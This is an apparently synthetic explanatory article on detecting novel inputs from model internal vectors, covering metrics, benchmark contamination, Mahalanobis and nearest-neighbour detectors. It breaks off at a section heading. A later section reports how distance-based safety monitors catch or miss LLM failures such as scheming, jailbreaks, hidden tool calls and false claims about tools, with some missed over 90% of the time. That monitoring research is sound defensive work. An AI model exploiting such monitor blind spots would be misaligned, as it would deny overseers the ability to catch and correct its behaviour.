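# Detecting novel inputs from a model's internal representations

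## What a novel input is and how a detector is judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a machine-learning model differs from the inputs its operators prepared it for. A detector runs alongside the model, computes one number for each input, and flags the input when that number is too high. One family of detectors computes the number from the model's internal vectors, which are the intermediate results the model computes between input and answer.

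*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A retailer runs a chat assistant, built on a large language model, to handle order tracking and returns, and a customer asks it for medical advice. The model can write about medicine, so it will probably answer as fluently as it does about orders, although nobody at the retailer has checked its medical answers. The retailer would rather reject the question or redirect it before the model answers, without turning away customers who need help with orders or returns.

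### From an input to a vector

A language model first splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes new vectors from the previous layer's, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The last token's vector can contain information from the whole request, so detectors often use that one. Li and colleagues write it as $z_\ell(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\ell$ is the layer. It usually has thousands of dimensions. Image models do much the same with patches of a picture. Such a vector is the model's internal representation of the input at that layer. Many authors call it the features or the hidden state, and call the trained model that produces it the backbone.

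In an image classifier, the step from the last vector to the answer is short enough to write out. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, divide a classifier into an encoder, which turns the input into its final vector $h$, and a linear head, which computes one raw score per class, $f = Wh + b$. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into probabilities:

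$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

These probabilities always sum to one over the classes the model has, which leaves no probability for "none of these". If a classifier with three classes gives raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.99. Subtracting 10 from every score gives −4, −9 and −10, but the top class still gets 0.99 because only the differences between scores matter. An input with little support for any class can therefore be classified as confidently as a clear example of one, provided one class scores well above the others.

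In practice, networks often make high-confidence predictions on irrelevant or even unrecognisable images, as Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) noted in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced an early detector called ODIN. Confidence is still some evidence of whether an input is novel, since known inputs tend to receive higher confidence on average, and the top softmax probability remains the standard baseline for new detectors to beat.

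### Novel compared with what?

An input is novel only relative to a reference set, the known inputs whose representations define what is ordinary. *OpenOOD* (2022), an early attempt to standardise testing, therefore leaves the choice of distribution to the application. The retailer's reference set is a collection of requests about orders and returns. The medical question is new to the service but not to the language model, because the model's pretraining data almost certainly contain a great deal of medical text.

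In an extreme example from the SCOPE experiments, Li and colleagues took Banking77, a collection of bank customers' requests sorted into 77 intents, and declared 38 intents inside the service and 39 outside. Both groups are messages to a bank, and an operator who divided the intents differently would have a different set of novel inputs.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, could not find a formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed their own. A distribution is OOD relative to a known, in-distribution (ID) one if, for every fraction $\delta$ below 1 and every positive $\epsilon$, some region holds more than $\delta$ of the new distribution's probability and less than $\epsilon$ of the known one's. Nearly all the new data then fall where known data never do, as photographs of cars do relative to a set of labelled animal photographs. This strict definition rules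 out overlap between the two kinds of data, and it describes whole distributions, whereas a detector has to judge one input at a time. In their experiments, they use a simpler rule that counts an image as novel if its true class is not on the list of known classes.

That rule covers only some of what people mean by unfamiliar. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from driving, where a car whose training data came from city streets may meet a kangaroo (an unseen class), a vehicle with a large bullbar (a known class with an unusual part), or ordinary traffic in unfamiliar weather. People disagree about whether a detector should flag an input that differs only in appearance. Under the label rule, a blurred image of a dog is not novel, because its correct label is still "dog".

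Novelty also differs from error, so a good error detector may be a poor novelty detector. The shop assistant may misread a routine returns question, and it may answer the medical question correctly. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the two problems separately, simple scores based on output probabilities were best at finding known images that the classifier had mislabelled. The best scores for finding novel images depended on the type of network and on how novel the images were.

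Drift, by contrast, is a property of the whole stream of inputs, so one strange request does not amount to drift. For example, the share of questions about returns may double after Christmas even if every question is familiar. A detector that scores requests one by one could miss this change.

Novelty comes in degrees. Near novelty closely resembles the reference data and far novelty plainly does not, but researchers draw the boundary differently. *OpenOOD* counts a collection as near if only the meaning of the images changes, and as far if their general look changes too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure distance from the reference data with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared vector space, and sort collections into near, mid and far. They class the same set of house-number photographs as mid for one reference collection and far for another.

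### The parts of a detector

Besides the reference set, a detector needs a novelty score and a threshold $\lambda$. The score is a function $S(x)$ that gives each input one number, meant to be higher for novel inputs, though some authors reverse the scale. Zhang and colleagues' rule is to flag $x$ when $S(x) \ge \lambda$.

To choose $\lambda$, the operator scores a calibration set, a separate batch of ID inputs, and might pick the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. The batch must be separate because a detector tends to give the reference inputs it was fitted to lower scores than new ID inputs, so a threshold based on those scores would flag too many new ID inputs. SCOPE uses 70% of the ID data for fitting, 10% for calibration and 20% for the final test. Under certain assumptions, a threshold chosen this way comes with a guarantee on false alarms.

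The last part is the action that follows a flag. The shop rejects or reroutes the request. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) mentions human review or a switch to a more cautious fallback policy. The action affects how many false alarms an operator can tolerate, since an unnecessary check by a clerk is much less harmful than a car braking unnecessarily on a motorway.

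### Ten scores, several verdicts

Suppose the retailer scores ten requests. The five ordinary ones get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 (the 8 is a refund request written in verse). The five novel ones get 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of novel inputs that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

| Flag scores above | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
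|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |
| 6 | 20% | 60% |
| 8 | 0% | 40% |

The most common summary, AUROC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random ID input. Here there are 25 such pairs. The novel scores 9 and 10 each exceed all five ID scores, and 5, 6 and 7 each exceed four, so the novel input scores higher in 22 pairs and the AUROC is 0.88. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the detector tends to score ID inputs higher than novel ones.

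Li and colleagues scored inputs by the confidence of the language model Llama 2, measured as its top output probability. The AUROC was 0.91 with travel requests as the known set, 0.64 with film reviews, and 0.47 on the divided bank requests, which is slightly worse than chance.

Only the order of the scores affects AUROC. If the score of 10 above became 1,000, the AUROC would still be 0.88. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that this hides how sensitive a detector's performance may be to the choice of threshold. They also point out that a deployed system uses one threshold for all inputs, whereas benchmark results often imply a new one for each test set. They fixed one threshold for ODIN at which it accepted 95% of the known images. It then missed 4% of the novel images from one collection,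 11% from a second and 51% from a third, even though its AUROC on the third was 0.90.

Many papers therefore add FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The name covers two measures, depending on which class is treated as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of novel inputs the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues treat novel inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags as novel when it catches 95% of novel inputs.

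The two versions of FPR95 give very different results on the ten scores. With five inputs in each group, reaching 95% means getting all five right. Accepting every ordinary request requires a threshold of 8, which lets through the novel requests scoring 5, 6 and 7, so FPR95 is 60%. Catching every novel request requires a threshold of 4, where the only false alarm is the refund request in verse, so FPR95 is 20%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) reports that some papers cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation. AUROC avoids this confusion because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

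Detection error, which averages the two error rates with equal weight, has a similar problem because some papers compute it at the 95% point and others report its lowest value at any threshold. On the ten scores, with ID inputs as positive, the first method gives 30% and the second gives 10%.

None of these figures reflects how rare novel inputs are. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are novel and the retailer uses the threshold of 4. The detector flags all 10, but also 198 of the 990 ordinary requests, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does reflect rarity, because precision is the share of flags that are correct. Its value therefore depends on the proportion of novel inputs in the test, and Hendrycks and colleagues used one novel input for every five known ones, far more than many services would see.

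### ImageNet and the trouble with its test sets

Most of the evidence on image models comes from one setup. The known images are from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the novel ones are from other collections. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the ID test set is 45,000 ImageNet validation images. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and a smaller set called NINCO. The far group contains iNaturalist (plants and other species), Textures and OpenImage-O. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses the same five novel collections.

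ImageNet's classes are too varied for the collections to be sorted by meaning, so the benchmark groups them by how well existing detectors did on them, and "near" here largely means "hard". With a standard ResNet-50 classifier, the softmax baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.76 on the near group and 0.85 on the far group, but grouping the collections this way made some gap inevitable.

A worse problem was that many of the supposedly novel test images contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the popular test collections. Excluding unclear images, it found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. The rates were much lower for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and the iNaturalist plants (2.5%). Sometimes a whole category overlapped, as "hayfield"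 does with ImageNet's "hay". In other cases the known object was incidental, such as a plate next to a table knife.

Contamination of this kind penalises good models. A strong classifier confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, in a photograph of a desert road, and the benchmark counted this as a miss. A weaker classifier recognised nothing in the same photograph and was scored as correct. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector supposedly missed contained a known object. Removing the contaminated images also widened the gaps between detectors, so the old test sets had distorted comparisons as well as absolute scores.

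Their replacement, NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The three authors inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of an object from an ImageNet class, along with any doubtful cases. Some of the remaining images are very hard for detectors. The detector with the best average performance accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as familiar, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels.

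The NINCO paper also tests detectors on synthetic images that any detector should catch, and several strong methods failed badly on them. One method used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an internal vector lies from the average of the known data. With a pretrained ConvNeXt classifier, it did well on NINCO but accepted every plain black, white and grey image as familiar. A broken or covered camera produces such images, and a detector's average score on natural photographs would not reveal that it misses them.

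The known half of the benchmark has errors too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators confirmed 655 as novel and found a known class in 962, but could not settle the remaining 980 even with reverse image search. The 655 novel images are 1.3% of the validation set. A perfect detector would flag them all, and older tests would have counted them as false alarms, which is about a quarter of the 5% that the ID-positive FPR95 allows.

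The 655 images are a much harder test set than NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested both collections with the EVA02-L classifier and report results for the best of 21 detectors on each. When the detector accepts 95% of known images, it also wrongly accepts 16.9% of NINCO images and 65.0% of the 655. Part of the difference may arise because NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, and a detector might pick up on that instead of on the objects. The new images are also a selected group, since each had already passed a human check as a member of a known class. The 65% is therefore better read as a figure for the hardest cases than as a forecast for ordinary use.

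## The view that novelty is distance from known data

An image classifier reduces its last internal vector, often a thousand numbers or more, to one score per class. A distance-based detector compares the full vector for a new input with those of the reference set and uses the distance as the novelty score. This relies on the assumption that familiar inputs produce vectors close to those of the reference set.

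This view is appealing largely for practical reasons. The operator runs the reference inputs through the finished model once and stores a summary of their vectors. Each new input then needs only the forward pass that the model performs anyway, plus a small calculation. The model needs no retraining, which matters because, as *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) points out, many of the best models were pretrained on large datasets that may not be public. The detector also needs no examples of novel inputs. The retailer with the chat assistant could build a detector from past requests about orders and returns, without guessing what else customers might ask.

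### The Mahalanobis detector

The standard version comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from a trained classifier and the final vector $z$ of each training input, and has four steps:

1. Average the training vectors in each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences.
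3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from its vector to each class mean.
4. Use the smallest of these distances as the novelty score.

In symbols, with $N$ training inputs of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

$$S(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

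The covariance matrix measures how much the vectors vary in each direction around their class means. All classes share one matrix because there is too little data to estimate a separate one for each. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class.

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by its variance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) expresses the distance as a sum over the independent directions of variation, $\sum_i a_i^2/\lambda_i$. Here $a_i$ is how far the vector lies from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the known data along that direction.

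Suppose a class in two dimensions has its mean at zero, with a variance of 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. The point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/4 = 2.25 from the mean. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean in plain distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.25/0.25 = 9. Members of the class often stray 3 units in the first direction, which is 1.5 standard deviations, but rarely stray 1.5 units in the second, which is 3 standard deviations.

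There is also a theoretical reason to prefer this distance to the classifier's own confidence. Suppose the vectors in each class follow a Gaussian distribution around $\mu_c$ with the shared covariance $\Sigma$, and all classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ is then proportional to $e^{-d_c^2/2}$, where $d_c^2$ is the squared distance to that class. Expanding $d_c^2$ gives

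$$z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The other two are a linear function of $z$ plus a constant, as in an ordinary softmax classifier. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the first term, which grows without limit as $z$ moves away in any direction, so it can reveal a vector far from every class that softmax probabilities can miss.

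This argument derives a softmax classifier from Gaussian vectors, but the converse does not follow, because softmax training does not force the vectors into Gaussian clusters. Lee and colleagues say only that the vectors might form such clusters. As support, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean and matched the original classifier's accuracy.

Lee and colleagues tested detection with CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as the known data and photographs of house numbers as the novel data, setting the threshold to accept 95% of known images. The softmax baseline detected 32.5% of the novel images, the plain distance 54.5% and ODIN 86.6%. Their full method detected 96.4%, but it added two steps to the plain distance. It slightly changes the pixels of each input to reduce its distance, which requires a backward pass through the network, and it combines distances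 from several layers, with weights fitted on validation data. The 96.4% is therefore weak evidence for measuring distance in one layer with one forward pass.

### Subtracting the distance to the whole dataset

The plain Mahalanobis distance detects novel inputs less well when they resemble the known data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examines why, using CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different classes, as the novel data. The distance reached an AUROC of only 0.75. Splitting it into separate directions showed that novel images lay further out than known ones in the 120 directions with the most variance, but that the two groups looked alike in the many remaining directions. Those remaining directions still added a large amount to every score, which obscured the difference in the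 first 120.

Their remedy, the Relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training vectors together, without using the class labels. It then subtracts the squared distance to that overall Gaussian, $d_0^2$, from the distance to each class:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c\,(d_c^2 - d_0^2)$$

Suppose the class in the example above is one of many whose means differ only in the first direction, and that the variance over all classes together is 36 in that direction and still 0.25 in the second. If the overall mean is also zero and this class is still the nearest, the relative distance of (3, 0) is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2 and that of (0, 1.5) is 9 − 9 = 0, which reverses the order of the two points. The subtraction cancels any distance along directions in which the classes do not differ. That helps if those directions contain only noise, but a point at (0, 15), thirty standard deviations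 from the mean, would also score 0.

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative distance raised the AUROC to 0.81. The gain was larger on digital assistant requests sorted by intent, where Ren and colleagues used vectors from BERT, a language model, with only general pretraining. The AUROC there rose from 0.75 to 0.92. After they fine-tuned BERT on the known intents, both versions of the distance scored 0.98. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes the directions that do not help separate the classes, so the subtraction makes little difference.

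Fine-tuning did not always close the gap between the two versions. On a task that sorts DNA sequences by bacterial origin, the plain distance reached an AUROC of only 0.56 after fine-tuning, while the relative distance reached 0.72. The plain distance can even get worse as the model improves. In a smaller network trained from scratch on the same task, test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% between an early and a late stage of training, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53.

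Low-variance directions can carry useful signal rather than noise. When Janiak and colleagues recomputed the distance with only some of the directions, the best detection for one vision transformer came mainly from those with the least variance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that a simplified relative distance performed worse than the plain one in preliminary tests on language models. The relative distance also depends on having classes. If the retailer's requests carry no labels and form a single group, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are identical and every input scores zero.

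Novel inputs that are close to the known data remain difficult to detect with the plain distance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirmed this with a ResNet-18 classifier on the OpenOOD benchmark, and improved both the plain and the relative distance by adjusting the covariance matrix. Detection therefore depends on the choice of mean and covariance as well as on the use of distance.

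### Distance without a Gaussian

A Gaussian may be the wrong shape for the data. If the vectors of a class form a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty centre. A new vector at that mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though no known input is near it.

The k-nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by storing the reference vectors themselves. It finds the $k$-th closest one to the new vector and uses the distance to it as the score:

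$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

A vector in the middle of the ring now scores high. With $k = 1$, a single odd or mislabelled reference input could make every input near it look familiar, and a larger $k$ reduces that risk. Implementations usually rescale all vectors to unit length first, so the comparison depends only on their directions.

This approach must compare every new input with stored examples, which can become demanding for large datasets, as *ReMaD* (2026) notes. Storing a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images takes about 5 gigabytes at ordinary precision, compared with about 8 megabytes for the class means and covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis detector. Approximate search and smaller reference sets reduce these demands, though a smaller set may leave out rare but legitimate inputs.

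More flexible methods have improved detection less than the ring example might suggest. Plain neighbour distance weights every direction equally, so in the two-dimensional example above it would not reflect that 1.5 units in one direction is more unusual than 3 units in the other. More elaborate density models have not clearly outperformed the single Gaussian either. Ren and colleagues replaced their Gaussians with normalising flows, neural networks that can learn complicated distributions. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the flow version of the relative score reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the Gaussian version. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* reports that flows only matched the Mahalanobis distance on the language model Llama 3.1. Although the real distributions are not Gaussian, a better-fitting density is harder to estimate in a thousand dimensions and may not separate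 novel inputs any better.

### How much of a vector lies in unusual directions

Another group of scores depends less on where a vector lies among the known data and more on which directions it extends along. The vectors may have a thousand dimensions, but most of the variation in the known data often lies along far fewer directions. Principal component analysis finds these directions, which span the main subspace. A novel input may activate features that known inputs seldom activate, and then more of its vector will lie outside that subspace.

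If the columns of $P$ are the main directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, then $PP^\top z$ is the part of the vector inside the subspace, and the length of what remains is

$$r(z) = \lVert z - PP^\top z\rVert$$

According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, a detector called ViM rescales this leftover length and appends it to the classifier's raw scores as the score of an extra class. The softmax function then assigns a probability to that class. This supplies the missing "none of these" option and lets the detector combine evidence from the internal vector and the output.

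NECO uses a ratio instead, the length inside the subspace divided by the total length:

$$q(z) = \frac{\lVert P^\top z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

A low $q$ suggests novelty. Suppose the main subspace is the horizontal axis and a new vector is (3, 4). The vector has length 5, and its components inside and outside the subspace have lengths 3 and 4, so $r$ is 4 and $q$ is 3/5, or 0.6. Doubling the vector to (6, 8) doubles $r$ to 8 but leaves $q$ at 0.6. The ratio $q$ depends only on the vector's direction, whereas the leftover length $r$ also rises when the network responds more strongly to an input as a whole.

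Neither measure covers everything that a distance does. A vector can lie entirely inside the main subspace and still be far from every class, for instance in a gap between two clusters or far out along a common direction. Its leftover length would be zero. ViM also uses the class scores, which may compensate for this, and the Mahalanobis distance includes the position inside the subspace.

### The effect of vector length

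Feature length also explains many of the Mahalanobis detector's failures. Müller and Hein compared SwinV2-B with a vision transformer trained using a recipe known as augreg. SwinV2-B was more accurate on ImageNet, at 87.1% against 84.5%, but the plain Mahalanobis distance detected novel images less reliably on it. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of the novel images in NINCO on SwinV2-B, compared with 31.3% on the augreg transformer.

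If the vectors were Gaussian with a shared covariance, nearly all vectors in a class would have about the same length, because in a thousand dimensions so many independent variations average out. The augreg transformer's vectors behaved roughly that way. SwinV2-B's vectors varied widely in length, both within and between classes.

A shared covariance fits poorly when vector length varies between classes. Suppose one class produces vectors twice as long as another's and deviates twice as far from its mean. Along some direction, the variance might be 4 in the long class and 1 in the short class, so with equal numbers of images the shared estimate is 2.5. A deviation of one standard deviation then has a squared distance of 4/2.5 = 1.6 in the long class but only 1/2.5 = 0.4 in the short class. As a result, familiar inputs with long vectors look too unusual, and inputs with short vectors look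 too ordinary.

On SwinV2-B, longer vectors tended to get higher novelty scores, whether the image was known or novel. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the vectors of novel images and worsened when they shortened them. The same effect explains why Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the detector accepted plain black and grey images as familiar. Images with little variation in colour often produce weak activations, which make the vector short and therefore the distance small.

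Mahalanobis++ divides every vector by its own length before doing anything else:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The method then computes the means, the covariance and the distances from these unit-length vectors. On SwinV2-B, this cut the share of NINCO images accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%, level with the augreg transformer under the plain distance. The false alarms also spread more evenly across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, coming from 728 classes after rescaling, compared with 634 under the plain distance. If false alarms fell on known images at random, they would come from roughly 900 classes, so some classes still have more than their share.

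Müller and Hein compared the scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers and the five usual collections of novel images. For each score, the table gives the average share of novel images wrongly accepted when 95% of known images were accepted.

| Score | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 52.7% |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 48.9% |
| NECO | 46.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
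| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis on unit-length vectors | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Rescaling improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions used the augreg recipe, whose vectors already had well-behaved lengths. On three models, the plain distance failed between 5 and 14 of the 17 synthetic tests, which include the plain-coloured images, and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

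These results are strong for a one-line change, and they support the explanation of the problem as well as the fix. Still, an average of 34.9% means that about a third of the supposedly novel images pass as familiar at a false alarm rate of 5%. Contaminated test images inflate that share somewhat, but even on NINCO the best model missed 18.4%.

Dividing a vector by its length also discards information. Some earlier detectors treat a short vector as a sign of novelty, but Müller and Hein reply that this pattern does not hold across networks. Janiak and colleagues keep part of the length by dividing by $\lVert z\rVert^\beta$. They choose $\beta$ for each model because each of these distances works much better on some backbones than on others.

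### Reducing many token vectors to one

The distances above compare single vectors, but a language model produces a vector for every token. The simplest solution is to average the token vectors. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this for a safety filter, using vectors from the second-to-last layer. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from the average to the mean of known safe prompts and to the mean of known unsafe ones, and flags a prompt if the nearer mean is too far away.

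Averaging a text's tokens can hide what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. Every known text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every novel text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can distinguish them.

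Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a set of directions $w_j$, and along each of them it gives more weight to tokens that point that way. With $z_s$ for the vector of token $s$, the weights come from a softmax over the tokens:

$$a_s = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_t}}$$

For each direction $w_j$, the method computes the weighted average of $w_j^\top z_s$ over the new text, subtracts the corresponding average over all tokens in the reference set, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares over all directions. When $\beta$ is zero, all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many directions as dimensions, the score is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

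In the small example, with $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the two tokens of a known text have values of 2 and −2 along $w$. The first gets a weight of 0.98 and the second 0.02, so the weighted average is 1.93. Both tokens of a novel text have the value 0, so their average is 0 whatever the weights are. The reference value is 1.93, so the squared distance from it is 0 for the known text and 3.7 for the novel text.

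Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a summarisation model trained on BBC news articles, with four other kinds of text as novel inputs. Each method used the vectors from the model's encoder and was set to accept 95% of the known articles. The averaged Mahalanobis distance accepted 39.7% of the novel texts, k-nearest-neighbour distance 60.6%, and AP-OOD 4.7%. The largest difference was on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, the hardest of the four to detect, where the Mahalanobis distance accepted 92.2% and AP-OOD 12.9%. The difference between news publishers matters in practice, because earlier researchers had seen a BBC-trained summariser respond to CNN articles with a line about image copyright.

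The improvement was much smaller for English-to-French translation, where AP-OOD missed 70.4% of novel inputs, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method. AP-OOD is also less simple than the original method because it requires training the directions $w_j$ on the reference set, though it doesn't change the language model or require novel examples.

Another option is to skip the pooling. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which looks for impending failures in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, computes a Mahalanobis distance at each token position and takes the largest, so one very unusual position is enough to raise the score.

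### Distance as a safety monitor

Several groups now use distance to look for harmful text. They describe safe use and flag whatever departs from it, so nobody has to list every kind of attack in advance. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) build a detector of this kind from about 40,000 ordinary instructions and questions. Three separate text encoders, rather than the deployed model, each turn a prompt into a unit-length vector, and the detector describes the surroundings of each vector with four nearest-neighbour measures.

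Two of the measures use a ball around every safe example, just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest safe neighbours. One checks whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and the other counts how many contain it. The remaining two use a ball around the new prompt, large enough to contain its $k$ nearest neighbours among the prompts under test, and check for safe examples inside it. Computing the four measures with each of three encoders gives twelve numbers, which a simple density model or one-class classifier, fitted only to safe text, turns into a score. Because the second pair of measures uses the other prompts under test, a prompt's score can depend on which others are tested with it.

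The detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts at a threshold that catches 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval collection, while the best competing method flagged 75.2%. The test favours a distance-based detector because the harmful texts come from OffensEval and the safe ones from a held-out part of the instruction data. A detector could do well by distinguishing social media posts from instructions, whether or not the posts are offensive. The same mismatch may inflate the results in other languages, since the safe reference text is English.

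*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a stricter test of distance for safety monitoring. It is built around guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a conversation is safe. Commercial guard models are trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a new one, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had left out. For three of the seven, the user's prompts resemble the training prompts and only the assistant's response is unusual, so a difference in the source of the prompts cannot explain a detection.

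They computed the Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's final-layer vector at the last token, with a single Gaussian fitted to safe conversations, and added a multiple of it to the guard model's own score. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. With a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, the detection rates were:

| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
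|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour towards the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Feng and colleagues report an average that rises from 38.8% to 44.8%, but it includes a familiar kind of unsafe conversation, which the guard model already caught about nine times in ten. Over the seven new kinds alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 38.1%. The distance is therefore a useful supplement, especially for jailbreaks, but the combined monitor still misses more than 90% of the failures in each of the last three rows.

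Most of the gain depended on the choice of vector. When Feng and colleagues used the mean of the guard model's token vectors instead of the last token's vector, the seven-way average was 31.9%, barely above the guard model alone. The last token's vector from the original Gemma model, before any safety training, gave 32.1%. They suggest that the guard model's last token works best because its training concentrates safety information there.

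MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to test inputs that are unfamiliar but safe. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set, which cut that share to 7.6% and left the average detection rate for unsafe conversations at 44.8%.

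## The view that a novel input fits no existing cluster

The retailer's past requests probably fall into groups, such as late parcels, returns and refunds. A clustering algorithm can look for such groups in the model's internal vectors without any labels. The most common one, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centroids, then repeatedly assigns each reference vector to the nearest centroid and moves each centroid to the mean of its assigned vectors. Once the assignments stop changing, each new input joins the cluster whose centroid is nearest.

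Assigning each input to its nearest cluster doesn't by itself detect novel inputs, because some centroid is always the nearest. If the clusters cover late parcels, returns and refunds, a question about chest pain would still be assigned to one of them. Similarly, a softmax classifier divides all its probability among the classes it has. A detector therefore needs a rule for leaving an input unassigned.

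An early rule of this kind is the vigilance parameter in adaptive resonance theory, a family of neural network models that Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter developed in the 1970s and 1980s. In the version for on/off features, the network finds the stored category that best matches an input and computes the share of the input's active features that are also in the category's prototype. If the share is below the vigilance parameter, the network tries the next category, and if every category fails, it creates a new one. An input with ten active features, seven of them in the prototype, would join the category at a vigilance of 0.6 but not at 0.8. Higher vigilance therefore produces more, narrower categories.

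### A radius for each cluster

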